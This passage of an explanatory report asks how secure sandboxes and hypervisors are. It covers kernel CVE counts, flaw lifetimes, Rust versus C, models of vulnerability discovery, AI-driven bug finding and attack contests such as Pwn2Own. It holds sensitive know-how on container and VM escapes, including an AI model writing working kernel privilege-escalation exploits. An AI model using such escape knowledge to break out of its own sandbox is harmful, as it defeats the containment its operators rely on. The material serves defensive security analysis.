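| Year of fix | CVEs standing |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 |
| 2020 | 17 |
| 2021 | 732 |
| 2022 | 2,041 |
| 2023 | 1,464 |
| 2024 | 3,069 |
| 2025 | 2,421 |

The team that catalogs kernel bugs began in 2024 and has reviewed some earlier years much more than others. About 44% of its entries are for bugs that developers had fixed before the team existed. Having a thousand times more entries for 2022 than for 2019 therefore doesn't mean the kernel was a thousand times safer in 2019.

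Critics, including some kernel developers, complain that many of these fixes repaired no real vulnerability, as heise online's *Linux* reported in 2024. By then the team had issued about 3,375 numbers and withdrawn about a hundred after objections. Jones answers that nobody can grade the flaws reliably, because people configure the kernel in so many ways. A flaw that is unreachable on one system may be trivial to exploit on another, and a minor one may be a step in a longer attack. This is a good argument for installing every fix, but it also supports the critics' view of the count, which can't be an estimate of exploitable flaws if it includes every possible vulnerability.

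The number of CVEs fixed per kernel release has since risen from about 500 for much of the 6.x series to more than 1,500 for version 7.2, according to a slide by Kroah-Hartman described in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026). In July the team published 432 CVEs in two days, according to SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026). Many of the new findings are minor flaws in obscure drivers. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 patches in one batch were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications that came from AI tools. Some maintainers have responded by removing old code. One developer proposed deleting nearly 28,000 lines of networking drivers for hardware that almost nobody owns.

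A program in a container can use a kernel vulnerability only if the flawed code is in the version the host runs and is switched on. The program must also be able to reach that code through the system-call filter and with the privileges it has, and the flaw must give the attacker something better than a crash. The kernel's documentation doesn't estimate how many vulnerabilities meet these conditions. It says only that each system uses a small part of the source and that large numbers of CVEs won't be relevant to it. The kernel's CVE team doesn't try to work out which CVEs are relevant to a given system.

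Some direct evidence comes from kCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers who break out of a container by exploiting the kernel. In June 2023 Google published its lessons from 42 such exploits received since 2020. About 60% of them used io_uring, a kernel feature that speeds up reading and writing, and Google switched it off on its own production servers. Over the same period, kernel developers fixed thousands of bugs that now have CVE numbers. The 42 exploits are a minimum for how many were possible, because researchers had no reason to write one for every suitable flaw, and some may have sold theirs elsewhere.

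Even a tiny exploitable share would matter. Suppose 1% (an invented figure) of the CVEs fixed in version 7.2 of the kernel could have been used to escape an ordinary container. That would be about 15 ways to escape, all fixed in a single release, and a new release comes out every nine or ten weeks.

### How long flaws survive

A flaw is dangerous from the day a developer introduces it until the day the operator installs the fix. Two studies measured most of that period by tracing fixes back through the source code's history.

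In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter asked whether software gets safer with age. They studied seven and a half years and fifteen releases of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay unusual attention to security. For each of 140 reported vulnerabilities, they found the fix and then searched the project's archive for the change that introduced the flaw. They called a flaw foundational if it was present in the first release they studied.

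Foundational flaws, those already present in the first release, made up 62% of the total, and 61% of the lines in the last release also dated from the first. The median foundational flaw lasted at least 2.6 years, counting from the first release, when it might already have been years old. Reports of foundational flaws became less frequent over the period, so the old code was slowly improving. The code added in each release had between 0 and 33 vulnerabilities per million lines.

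Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues, in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), used a much larger sample: 5,914 CVEs in 11 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Tracing so many by hand would have taken too long, so they used a program to estimate when each flaw was introduced. It took a weighted average of the dates when developers had last changed the lines that the fix touched. The method is unreliable for any one flaw, but its averages were accurate when the researchers tested it on flaws whose origins were known.

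The average lifetime was just over four years, but it ranged from about two years in Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, to about seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. Within a project, lifetimes did not differ significantly between types of flaw.

The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as expected if every flaw had the same chance of discovery each year regardless of its age. For an average lifetime of four years, this distribution implies that a share e^(−*t*/4) of flaws survives for *t* years. About half last longer than 2.8 years, 29% longer than five and 8% longer than ten. About 2% last longer than 16 years, the age of the Januscape flaw in KVM, so a kernel with thousands of flaws would have dozens that last this long.

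Both studies could include only flaws that somebody had found. Any flaws still hidden have already outlived many in the samples, so the true average lifetime is probably longer.

A system remains exposed to a fixed flaw until its operator installs the fix. The kernel's developers publish fixes openly, so attackers can read them too. Linux Kernel Monkey Log's *Linux CVE assignment process* notes that the kernel's security team doesn't mark which changes are security fixes. An operator who installs only the changes that look important may therefore miss some security fixes. Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

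### Memory errors

Many of the most serious vulnerabilities are memory errors. In C and C++, which most operating systems are written in, the programmer must keep track of memory. A program may write past the end of the space set aside for some data or, as in Januscape, use memory after releasing it. An attacker who controls what goes into that memory can often take over the program.

Memory errors traditionally caused about 70% of serious vulnerabilities in large C and C++ products. The Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* reports that they caused over 60% of high-severity vulnerabilities in Android. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these errors. Its compiler rejects programs that might use memory after releasing it, and Rust programs check while running that memory accesses stay within bounds.

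Google began to write new parts of Android in Rust around 2021. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025 (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025). The absolute number matters more here, since a share can fall just because people report more flaws of other kinds.

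The number fell fast even though Google left most of the old C and C++ in place. Flaw lifetimes may explain this, as Google argued in 2024. If only 29% of flaws survive for five years, then code that nobody has touched for five years has about three and a half times fewer flaws than when it was new. Most flaws are in new code, so writing only the new code in Rust removes a large part of the problem.

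Google's *Memory safe languages in Android 13* (2022) reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's Rust code, while many C and C++ components had historically had more than one vulnerability per thousand lines. By late 2025 Google had found one memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release. That is about 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++.

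A single flaw is very little data. The usual 95% interval for one observed event runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 events, which would put the density between 0.005 and 1.1 flaws per million lines. Even the upper figure is about 900 times lower than the density for C and C++. The comparison is also imperfect because the Rust code does different jobs and is younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if nine out of ten flaws in the Rust code were undiscovered, the gap would be 500-fold. Google has promoted Rust for years and has an interest in the result, but it's hard to see how the choice of code could account for a difference this large.

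Much of the most privileged code is still written in C or C++. Android didn't get its first production Rust driver until version 6.12 of the kernel. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* (2026) reports that Google announced a Rust component for the Pixel 10's modem in April 2026, and that the modem otherwise runs tens of megabytes of C and C++ code.

Android's hypervisor is also written in C. Help Net Security's *Android's March 2026 security patch fixes over 100 flaws* (2026) lists six critical flaws in pKVM (a version of KVM meant to protect virtual machines even from the phone's main kernel) and the hypervisor code around it. According to Mynavi News' *Androidに緊急脆弱性を含む116件の脆弱性、アップデートを* (2026), two wrote outside the permitted memory, one used memory after it had been released, two were integer overflows (a number too large for its storage, which often leads to a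 memory error) and one was a logic error. Rust would have prevented the first three and probably limited the damage from the overflows, but it would not have prevented the logic error.

### What memory-safe languages leave in place

A logic error is a mistake in what a program decides, and a compiler has no way to check whether the decision is right. The same Android update fixed a critical flaw in which a component didn't check permissions properly. The container runtime runc is written in Go, a memory-safe language, but it still left a host directory open to the programs it was supposed to confine. Of the 48,185 CVEs that The Stack counted for 2025, over 8,000 were cross-site scripting flaws, in which a website passes an attacker's code on to other visitors. The choice of language hardly affects these flaws, and developers have known for decades how to prevent them.

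Misconfigurations don't depend on the language either. Even a bug-free sandbox written in Rust will expose the host's files if someone configures it to share them.

Rust also lets programmers suspend some of its guarantees in blocks marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as talking to hardware. Vander Stoep says these blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines. If they were as prone to memory-safety vulnerabilities as C, they should have produced about 200. Google has found one, a write past the end of a buffer in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder. Android's memory allocator had placed guard pages, which no program may touch, next to the buffer, so the error would have crashed the program instead of giving an attacker control. Unsafe blocks are much safer than ordinary C, perhaps because programmers review them so closely. But a sandbox contains more unsafe code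 than most programs because it works so near the hardware.

Finally, every language relies on the hardware working correctly, and Rowhammer is another hardware flaw besides Spectre and Meltdown. Researchers described this fault in memory chips in 2014. By reading one row of memory over and over, a program can change bits in adjacent rows, including rows it isn't allowed to access.

### From counts to one boundary

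Multiplying the line count by a published vulnerability density seems like a reasonable way to estimate how many vulnerabilities to expect in a 50,000-line monitor, about the size of Firecracker.

| Source of the density | Per million lines | Expected in 50,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Android, C and C++, memory errors only | about 1,000 | 50 |
| Linux kernel, all CVEs in Kroah-Hartman's tally | about 244 | 12 |
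| OpenBSD, highest figure for one release | 33 | 1.7 |
| Android, Rust, memory errors only | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The figures in the four rows differ by a factor of 5,000. The last row is the closest match for Firecracker, which is written in Rust, but that row excludes logic errors, which may be most of the flaws that remain. All four rows count only flaws that people found, so the figures depend on how hard people looked. None of them accounts for whether code inside the sandbox could reach the flaw.

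CVE counts are also an unreliable way to compare two sandboxes. A low count, like gVisor's short record of escapes, may only mean that few people have looked for flaws, and a high one may come from a team that reports every doubtful bug. The kernel's count would have been far lower under the rules of 2023, even with the same code.

The counts are more useful for deciding which features to disable and how quickly to install fixes. The kCTF exploits gave Google a good reason to disable io_uring, whatever the total number of kernel flaws. Since the kernel's developers now fix well over a thousand CVEs per release, an operator who puts off updates for a year is running a host with several thousand published flaws. Most will be irrelevant to the sandbox, but an attacker can search the list for the exceptions.

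## What do rates of discovery say about the flaws that remain?

Vulnerability counts include only flaws that somebody has found and reported, but an attacker who wants a zero-day needs one that the developers have missed. The rate at which people find flaws gives indirect evidence of how many remain, but a slowdown can mean either that few are left or that few people are looking.

### A model of the search

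Suppose a program contains *N* flaws, and each hour of searching has the same small chance *r* of finding any particular one. An attacker who searches for *h* hours finds about *N·r·h* flaws on average, as long as *r·h* is small. A defender who searches for *H* hours finds any given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−*rH*). If defenders fix all the flaws they find, an average of *N*·e^(−*rH*) remain.

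| | Many flaws, hard to find | Few flaws, easier to find |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws (*N*) | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Chance per hour of finding a given flaw (*r*) | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flaws an attacker expects in the first 1,000 hours | 1 | 0.1 |
| Defender's search (*H*) | 10,000,000 hours | 1,000,000 hours |
| Chance that the defender has found a given flaw | about 1% | 99.995% |
| Flaws left on average | about 990,000 | 0.0005 |

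In the first program, the defender searches 10,000 times as long as the attacker and fixes nearly 10,000 flaws, but has only a 1% chance of fixing the one the attacker found. In the second program, a tenth of that effort removes practically all the flaws.

The argument comes from Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper on the economics of security. (He is not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 Air Force report.) His attacker, Paddy, works for the Irish Republican Army and can spend 1,000 hours a year trying to break into a British Army computer. Brian, who defends it, benefits from 10 million hours of testing a year. Anderson wrote that Brian finds 100,000 bugs in the first year and has a 10% chance of having found the one Paddy found. But Anderson's inputs give about 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which makes his argument stronger. The printed results would need 100 million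 hours of testing.

Ross Anderson also considered how a defender might overcome this disadvantage. Even if only 1% of the bugs matter for security, and Paddy therefore needs about a hundred helpers, together they work far fewer hours than Brian. A single change, such as a new compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs, as Rust has since done for most memory errors. Designers could also make the security-critical part small enough for people to find all its bugs, which would move it from the first column towards the second. Anderson doubted that this would happen soon, because a minimal trusted computing base makes applications harder to write.

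In this model, an early rate of discovery says little about how many flaws a program has, because flaws first turn up at a rate of *N·r* per hour, and *N* can't be worked out from that product alone. If the first program had 100,000 flaws instead of a million, both programs would yield about one flaw per 10,000 hours, and nobody could tell them apart after a short search. They could be told apart only after searching long enough for the rate to fall. The rate halves after about 69,000 hours of search in the second program and about 693 million hours in the first.

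### Does fixing flaws use up the stock?

If most software resembles the first column, fixing individual flaws hardly helps. Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), looked for evidence that fixing them does help. A researcher who finds a flaw and keeps quiet does no harm unless an attacker finds it too. Publishing the flaw with a fix exposes everyone who is slow to install the fix. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw anyway, *C*ₛ the damage done while only attackers know of it, and *C*ₚ the damage done after publication. Publishing reduces expected damage only if *p* × (*C*ₛ + *C*ₚ) exceeds *C*ₚ. For example, if *C*ₛ is a quarter of *C*ₚ, *p* must exceed 80%.

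Rescorla estimated *p* from how quickly the stock of flaws was shrinking. Using a US government database, he examined Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, Red Hat Linux 7.0 and FreeBSD 4.0, which had between 39 and 111 recorded flaws each. He fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to each system's discovery rate and found no significant fall in any of them. He then grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in a released program. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

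With so few flaws per product, Rescorla's tests could easily have missed a moderate decline in the discovery rate. He claimed only that he couldn't rule out a constant rate, which is much weaker than showing that the rate was constant.

Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* with better data on one system, OpenBSD, for which they could follow a fixed body of old code. Reports of flaws in that code fell from 58 in the first half of their study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Of the seven standard software reliability models they tried, one fitted the data acceptably. Using that model, they estimated that 67.6% of the original flaws had been found by the end of 2005, which would leave about 42 of roughly 129 undiscovered.

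The 67.6% figure is much less certain than the drop in reports. The model that fitted, Musa's logarithmic model, normally has no fixed total of flaws, because its count keeps growing with the logarithm of time. Any percentage of the total therefore depends on where one decides to stop counting.

Ozment had already revised his view once. According to a note in an earlier 2005 paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, the larger data set showed depletion starting later and proceeding more slowly than he had first calculated. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They estimated that the remaining flaws were decreasing in both, but found that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their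 predecessors.

None of these studies measured how hard people were searching, as Ozment and Schechter acknowledged. OpenBSD's reports might have fallen partly because researchers lost interest. Effort made a large difference in other projects. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat, the number of vulnerability fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people committing them. OpenSSL had few reported flaws before 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read a server's memory. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that developers then found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016, while the number of changes per month tripled.

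Old code probably runs out of flaws where competent people keep looking for them, but this takes decades, and new code keeps introducing more.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Rediscovery is a more direct test of how many flaws remain. If two people search a program independently and keep finding the same flaws, there probably aren't many others that are easy to find. When Rescorla's paper appeared, a reader on a mailing list objected that, in his experience, others would find much the same bugs he did. Rescorla answered that the question was open and needed more study.

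Two reports published in 2017 gave different answers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the US research institute RAND, drew on rare access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery, though a quarter lasted less than a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

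These figures don't fit a single constant rate. If outsiders found 5.7% of the remaining flaws each year, the average life would be about 17 years. The RAND report uses different methods for the two figures and bases its lifetime estimates on 127 of the exploits, so neither figure is a clean measurement of *r*.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities reported to software makers and found that 12.7% had more than one independent finder. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

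Their first version, published that July, gave higher figures, which Naked Security reported as 15% to 20% within a year, from a sample of more than 4,300 flaws. Reviewers objected, and the authors checked the records by hand. Many of Chrome's "duplicates" had come from Google's own automated testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. The revised figures count only flaws that two different parties reported.

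The RAND sample contains flaws that specialists chose to turn into exploits and keep secret, and they had good reason to prefer flaws that others were unlikely to find. Herr and colleagues' sample comes from public reporting programmes, where many people search the same products for the same rewards, often with similar tools. Once a reported flaw is fixed, nobody has a reason to report it again, so the 12.7% leaves out people who would have found it later. RAND's private flaws stayed open for years, which gave outsiders more time to find them. The Intercept (2017) notes that the share of RAND's flaws that others also found rises from about 6% in a typical year to 40% over the whole 14 years.

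Both studies miss rediscoveries that were kept secret. Jason Healey of Columbia University told The Intercept that RAND had compared its collection with publicly disclosed flaws, whereas critics of government stockpiles worry that another state or a criminal group secretly holds the same exploit. The leak of exploits from the US National Security Agency gives a little evidence of secret rediscovery. Herr and colleagues note that somebody had already used one of the five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, but they warn against treating one in five as a rate.

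The low figures are bad news for a sandbox. If a state team keeps an exploit for the host's kernel, defenders will probably not find that flaw within the year, even if they find many others.

### Why further discoveries become expensive

Some flaws are harder to find than others, contrary to the simple model's assumption that all are equally hard. Searchers find the easy ones first, so each later flaw takes more work.

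Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk measured the rate of discovery for fuzzing, the most widely used automatic method of finding flaws. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and records the ones that make it crash. In *Fuzzing* (2020), they ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same flaws. But each additional flaw found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, not just adding a few.

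Suppose a program has ten flaws that take about one machine-day to find, ten that take about ten machine-days, ten that take about a hundred, and so on. A defender with ten times as many machines finds only ten more flaws in a day. The number found grows with the logarithm of the effort, as in the model that fitted OpenBSD.

A defender who has fuzzed a sandbox heavily therefore has some protection from an attacker with the same fuzzer, who would need many times the defender's machines to find much that is new. But the result applies to one search method on an unchanging program, and an attacker with a different method may easily find flaws that are hard to find with the fuzzer. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

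### What AI systems have found

AI systems search for flaws differently from fuzzers. A language model can read the source code, guess what the programmer overlooked, and write and run a test to check the guess.

Google's Big Sleep was one of the first such agents to find flaws in widely used software. In August 2025 Google announced its first batch of 20 vulnerabilities, mostly in open-source programs such as FFmpeg. The agent found and reproduced each flaw by itself, and a human expert checked the report before Google sent it. Since all 20 had passed that check, we can't use them to estimate how often Big Sleep was wrong.

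The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, allows a better estimate of what such systems miss. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in real open-source software. The finalists' systems together found 54 of these (77%), along with 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. If they found the same share of the real flaws, they missed about five. Planted flaws are probably easier to find, though, because people designed them to be findable, so the true number is likely to be higher.

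In January 2026 OpenSSL published fixes for 12 vulnerabilities, all found by AISLE, a company that searches code with AI. Some had been in the code for more than 20 years, so the intensive search that followed Heartbleed had missed them.

The numbers grew quickly after that. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla fixed in version 148. Two releases later, Mozilla fixed 271 found in its early tests of Claude Mythos Preview, and rated 180 of them high severity.

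Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. In May 2026 it reported that the model had rated 6,202 findings as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws. They agreed that 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) were high or critical. Anthropic sells access to its models and has an interest in the result, but Mozilla's own developers made the Firefox fixes, and they had no reason to fix flaws that weren't real.

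Cost figures are available for only a few of these searches. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on about a thousand runs against OpenBSD. The runs produced several dozen findings besides the best-known one, a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash the machine over the network. That flaw had been in OpenBSD for nearly all the years that the two OpenBSD studies covered. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total for all the runs is the useful figure.

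Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. The error let a guest write into the memory of the host's monitor process. Anthropic did not name the product because its makers had not yet fixed the flaw. The model could not turn the error into a working exploit, so it did not demonstrate an escape from the sandbox.

Maintainers' experience has been mixed. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, ended its reward programme in January 2026 after fewer than one in twenty of the reports in 2025 proved genuine. Much of the rest was plausible-looking, AI-generated text. A few months later he reported that a Mythos Preview scan of curl had listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but his team accepted only one, of low severity. One in five is far below Anthropic's 90.6%, although five reports from one project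 are too few to contradict an average over many.

Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel's security list, said in March 2026 that reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day, and that most were now correct. He also said the list now received duplicate reports of bugs from different people every day, which had never happened before. OpenAI also reported that its tool Codex Security had independently found vulnerable code matching four of six flaws that developers later fixed in dnsmasq, a program that provides network services on many routers.

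Rediscovery rates from 2017 probably understate how often people now rediscover flaws that AI tools can find. An exploit is less likely to stay secret for seven years if thousands of people can run a similar model on the same code. That weakens the advantage of a state team that stockpiles exploits, but several attackers may also find a flaw before the defenders fix it.

### Is the stock running out, or was it always larger than people thought?

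Mozilla's developers were optimistic when they released the 271 fixes, writing that defects are finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all. An excellent human researcher could have found every flaw that Mythos Preview found in Firefox, so the model had apparently not uncovered a new and endless supply. The curl result also fits this view. People had already searched curl with fuzzers, audits and earlier AI tools, and a much stronger model found just one more vulnerability, a minor one.

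The same Firefox figures also support a pessimistic reading. One model found 22 flaws, and shortly afterwards its successor found 271 in largely the same code, about twelve times as many. The first 22 were therefore a small share of the flaws present, and the next model may show that the 271 were too. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues from computing theory and security practice that any modern software in use always contains more undiscovered vulnerabilities. It contrasts the wording of two security writers, Dan Geer, who thought vulnerabilities scarce enough for someone to corner the world market in them, and Bruce Schneier, who called them plentiful but unevenly distributed.

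The two readings are compatible. Suppose a new tool makes everyone a thousand times better at finding the million flaws in the first column of the table. An attacker with 1,000 hours now expects to find about 1,000 flaws instead of one. But a defender who spends 10 million hours with the same tool leaves only about 45 of the million, and an attacker who starts after that expects to find 0.045 flaws in 1,000 hours. So the same improvement helps the attacker at first and the defender later, provided that the defender does the search and can fix the flaws it finds. Finding a large number of flaws shows that there were many to begin with, but it gives little information about how many remain.

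Better data could show how far along this process a given program is. The most useful figure would be the cost of finding each further confirmed flaw as the same model keeps searching the same version of the code. If that cost rises steeply, the model has found nearly all the flaws it can. A second model of a different kind should then search the same version. If it finds hardly any new flaws, there are probably few left. If it finds hundreds, the first model was running out only of the flaws it was able to find.

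We can estimate how many flaws software has the way ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. If one team finds 100 flaws, an independent team finds 80, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100 × 80 / 20 = 400. The teams have found 160 between them, which leaves 240. This estimate is usually too low because both teams find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap. Using two copies of the same model as the teams would make it lower still. Planting flaws, as DARPA did, has a similar weakness.

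Knowing the age of the flaws would help too. If new reports increasingly concern recently written code, developers are getting through the old flaws and mainly have to keep up with new ones. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw shows that the old ones had not all been fixed by April 2026. Public reports seldom give all this information together, and almost none separates the flaws that code inside a sandbox could reach from the rest. A company could collect these figures for its own sandbox by scanning it repeatedly.

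### From discovery to an installed fix

AI tools have so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them or installing the fixes. By May 2026 Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 high or critical flaws from its scan of open-source projects, and they had fixed 75. Many of the rest had been reported only recently, but fixing a flaw also takes time, because maintainers have to check the report, write a repair and test that it breaks nothing else. Some repairs don't fully remove the flaw.

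Installing a fix takes longer still. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws after fixes became available. About 8% were still open after a year. The government had specifically told people to repair these flaws, so ordinary ones probably last longer. Fixing the host's kernel is particularly inconvenient because the restart interrupts every sandbox on the machine.

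Attackers who read a published fix still have to write an exploit. Ablon and Bogart found that specialists took a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. In 2026 Anthropic gave the model Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and, in more than half of its attempts, wrote an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Not all of these exploits worked from inside a sandbox, but they show that an attacker may no longer need three weeks of a specialist's time.

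The number of published flaws unpatched on a host at any moment is roughly the rate at which relevant fixes appear multiplied by the delay in installing them. In the earlier invented example, each kernel release fixed about 15 ways to escape an ordinary container, and a release came out every nine or ten weeks. An operator who takes 55 days to install each fix would have about 12 known escape routes open at any time, and one who takes a week would have between one and two.

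## What does a failed attack by skilled people prove?

Companies also test sandboxes by asking people to break out of them. In a penetration test, a hired team looks for weaknesses in an agreed part of a system for a fixed number of days. A red team usually has a goal, such as reading a particular file on the host, and chooses its own route. Some red teams, such as the one that attacked drones in the US research programme HACMS, get the source code, which saves them from working out how the system functions. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a certain kind of flaw. A public contest sets a target, a date and a prize, and contestants prepare their attacks beforehand. AI agents now do some of this testing.

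A successful attack proves that there was a way out, but a failed one may mean either that the sandbox has no flaw within the attackers' reach or that they missed one. The failure is more reassuring the more likely they were to succeed if a flaw existed. Suppose there is a 50% chance before the test that the sandbox has a usable flaw. If the team would find such a flaw nine times out of ten, its failure reduces that chance to about 9%. If the team would find it only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 47%.

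These figures are invented, and a company rarely knows which kind of team it has hired. It can get some idea by planting flaws for the team to find, as DARPA did in its contest for AI systems, though real flaws may be harder to find.

### The attack on Multics

In the early 1970s, Paul Karger and Roger Schell of the US Air Force attacked Multics, which they considered the most secure operating system on the market. The Air Force wanted a shared Multics computer for the Pentagon and had asked Honeywell, the manufacturer, to strengthen the system. Honeywell replied that Multics was already secure enough, so the Air Force wanted evidence. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints their 1974 report with a commentary.

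Karger and Schell aimed to find one flaw in the hardware, one in the software and one in the operating procedures. The work took less than half of one person's time. They practised on an Air Force machine and then attacked the one at MIT, trying to leave no trace, as a spy would. When one attempt crashed the system, the maintenance staff blamed a disk error.

To test the hardware, they wrote a program that repeatedly checked whether any component was failing to enforce the rules. It ran about 69,000 tests over 1,100 hours, and no component failed. But while experimenting with the program, they found an unusual sequence of instructions that made the processor skip its access check. Honeywell indicated that a modification at MIT had introduced the error, and that engineers had then made the same change at every other site.

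They found three software flaws in about two hours. In the first, privileged code checked the location a user's program asked it to write to, but could then write to a different one. This mistake was much like the one behind PwnEscape. The second flaw came from moving a piece of privileged code into a less protected area to make it faster. The third arose because the designers had lifted a restriction on a register and never finished looking for code that relied on the restriction.

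The exercise, which included forging a user's identity and reading the password file, took about 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. It required the skill of a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of Multics. But identifying the hardware flaw took 60 of those hours, so a team with a one-week contract might well have missed it and reported that the hardware was sound.

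Honeywell's next processor happened to remove all the flaws described in the report, but a brief look at the new system revealed others. One of them took less than five hours to find and exploit.

Karger and Schell also tested whether anyone would notice a trap door, the kind of planted flaw that had worried Anderson's panel. They changed the Multics software at MIT, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped the change to the Pentagon. Karger and Schell hinted at it in their report, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when an audit at General Motors came across an odd error. The change was harmless, although altering one instruction would have made it dangerous.

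A real trap door opens only for someone who has a secret key, so testers without the key see a system that works normally. Karger and Schell therefore called tests by authorised attackers "utterly useless" for finding trap doors. They still saw a use for such tests in finding flaws that developers can repair. But like Anderson, they wrote that a team's failure to find flaws doesn't show that there are none.

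### Contests and bounties

In recent contests, skilled people have often got through boundaries that companies rely on. The best known contest is Pwn2Own, run by the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to the manufacturers. Contestants won $1,078,750 for 28 zero-days in 2025, according to SecurityWeek, and $1,298,250 for 47 a year later, according to *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day Three* (Paganini, 2026).

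Google runs an ongoing programme called kvmCTF, in which an attacker must use a zero-day in KVM to break into the host and collect a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked (Google, 2024). According to Dark Reading, participants book a time slot, log in to a virtual machine and attack the host from there.

| Target | Event | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| VMware ESXi | Pwn2Own, 2025 | $150,000 and $112,500 |
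| VMware Workstation | Pwn2Own, 2025 | $80,000 |
| Chrome | Google's bounty programme, 2025 | $250,000 |
| VMware ESXi, reaching another customer's machine | Pwn2Own, 2026 | $200,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | Pwn2Own, 2026 | $175,000 |
| KVM (Januscape) | kvmCTF, 2026 | $250,000 |
| Vercel Sandbox (PwnEscape) | Vercel's contest, 2026 | $50,000 |

SecurityWeek reported the rewards at Pwn2Own in 2025, and Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* gives those for 2026. The Chrome figure comes from Black & White Path's repost, *Google's 15‑Year Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $81.6 Million, 2025 Rewards Jump 40%*. Хакер reported the payment for Januscape, and Cybernews' *KVM sandbox fail* gives the one for PwnEscape.

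A clean record can mislead, as it did with ESXi, a hypervisor that companies use in their own data centres. STAR Labs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) reports that the firm's researcher Nguyễn Hoàng Thạch that year became the first person to break it at Pwn2Own. Another team broke it at the same event. According to STAR Labs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), Thạch broke it again the next year, this time also running code in another customer's virtual machine.

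In July 2026, Zero Day Initiative, which organises Pwn2Own, disclosed a flaw from the contest in ESXi's virtual network adapter. The adapter is an emulated device, the weak part of many virtual machines. *(Pwn2Own) VMware ESXi VMXNET3 espQueueMask Out-Of-Bounds Write Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) explains that the adapter didn't properly check data from the guest and could write past the end of an array. The attack on Edge used four logic errors and no memory errors, so a memory-safe language would not have prevented it.

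Some contest failures provide almost no evidence about the target's security, because an attacker outside a contest could try again the next day. Security Point Break (2026) reports that Giuseppe Calì couldn't get his ESXi exploit to work in the time allowed, at the same event where Thạch broke ESXi. The Zero Day Initiative (2026) recorded a similar failure against OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

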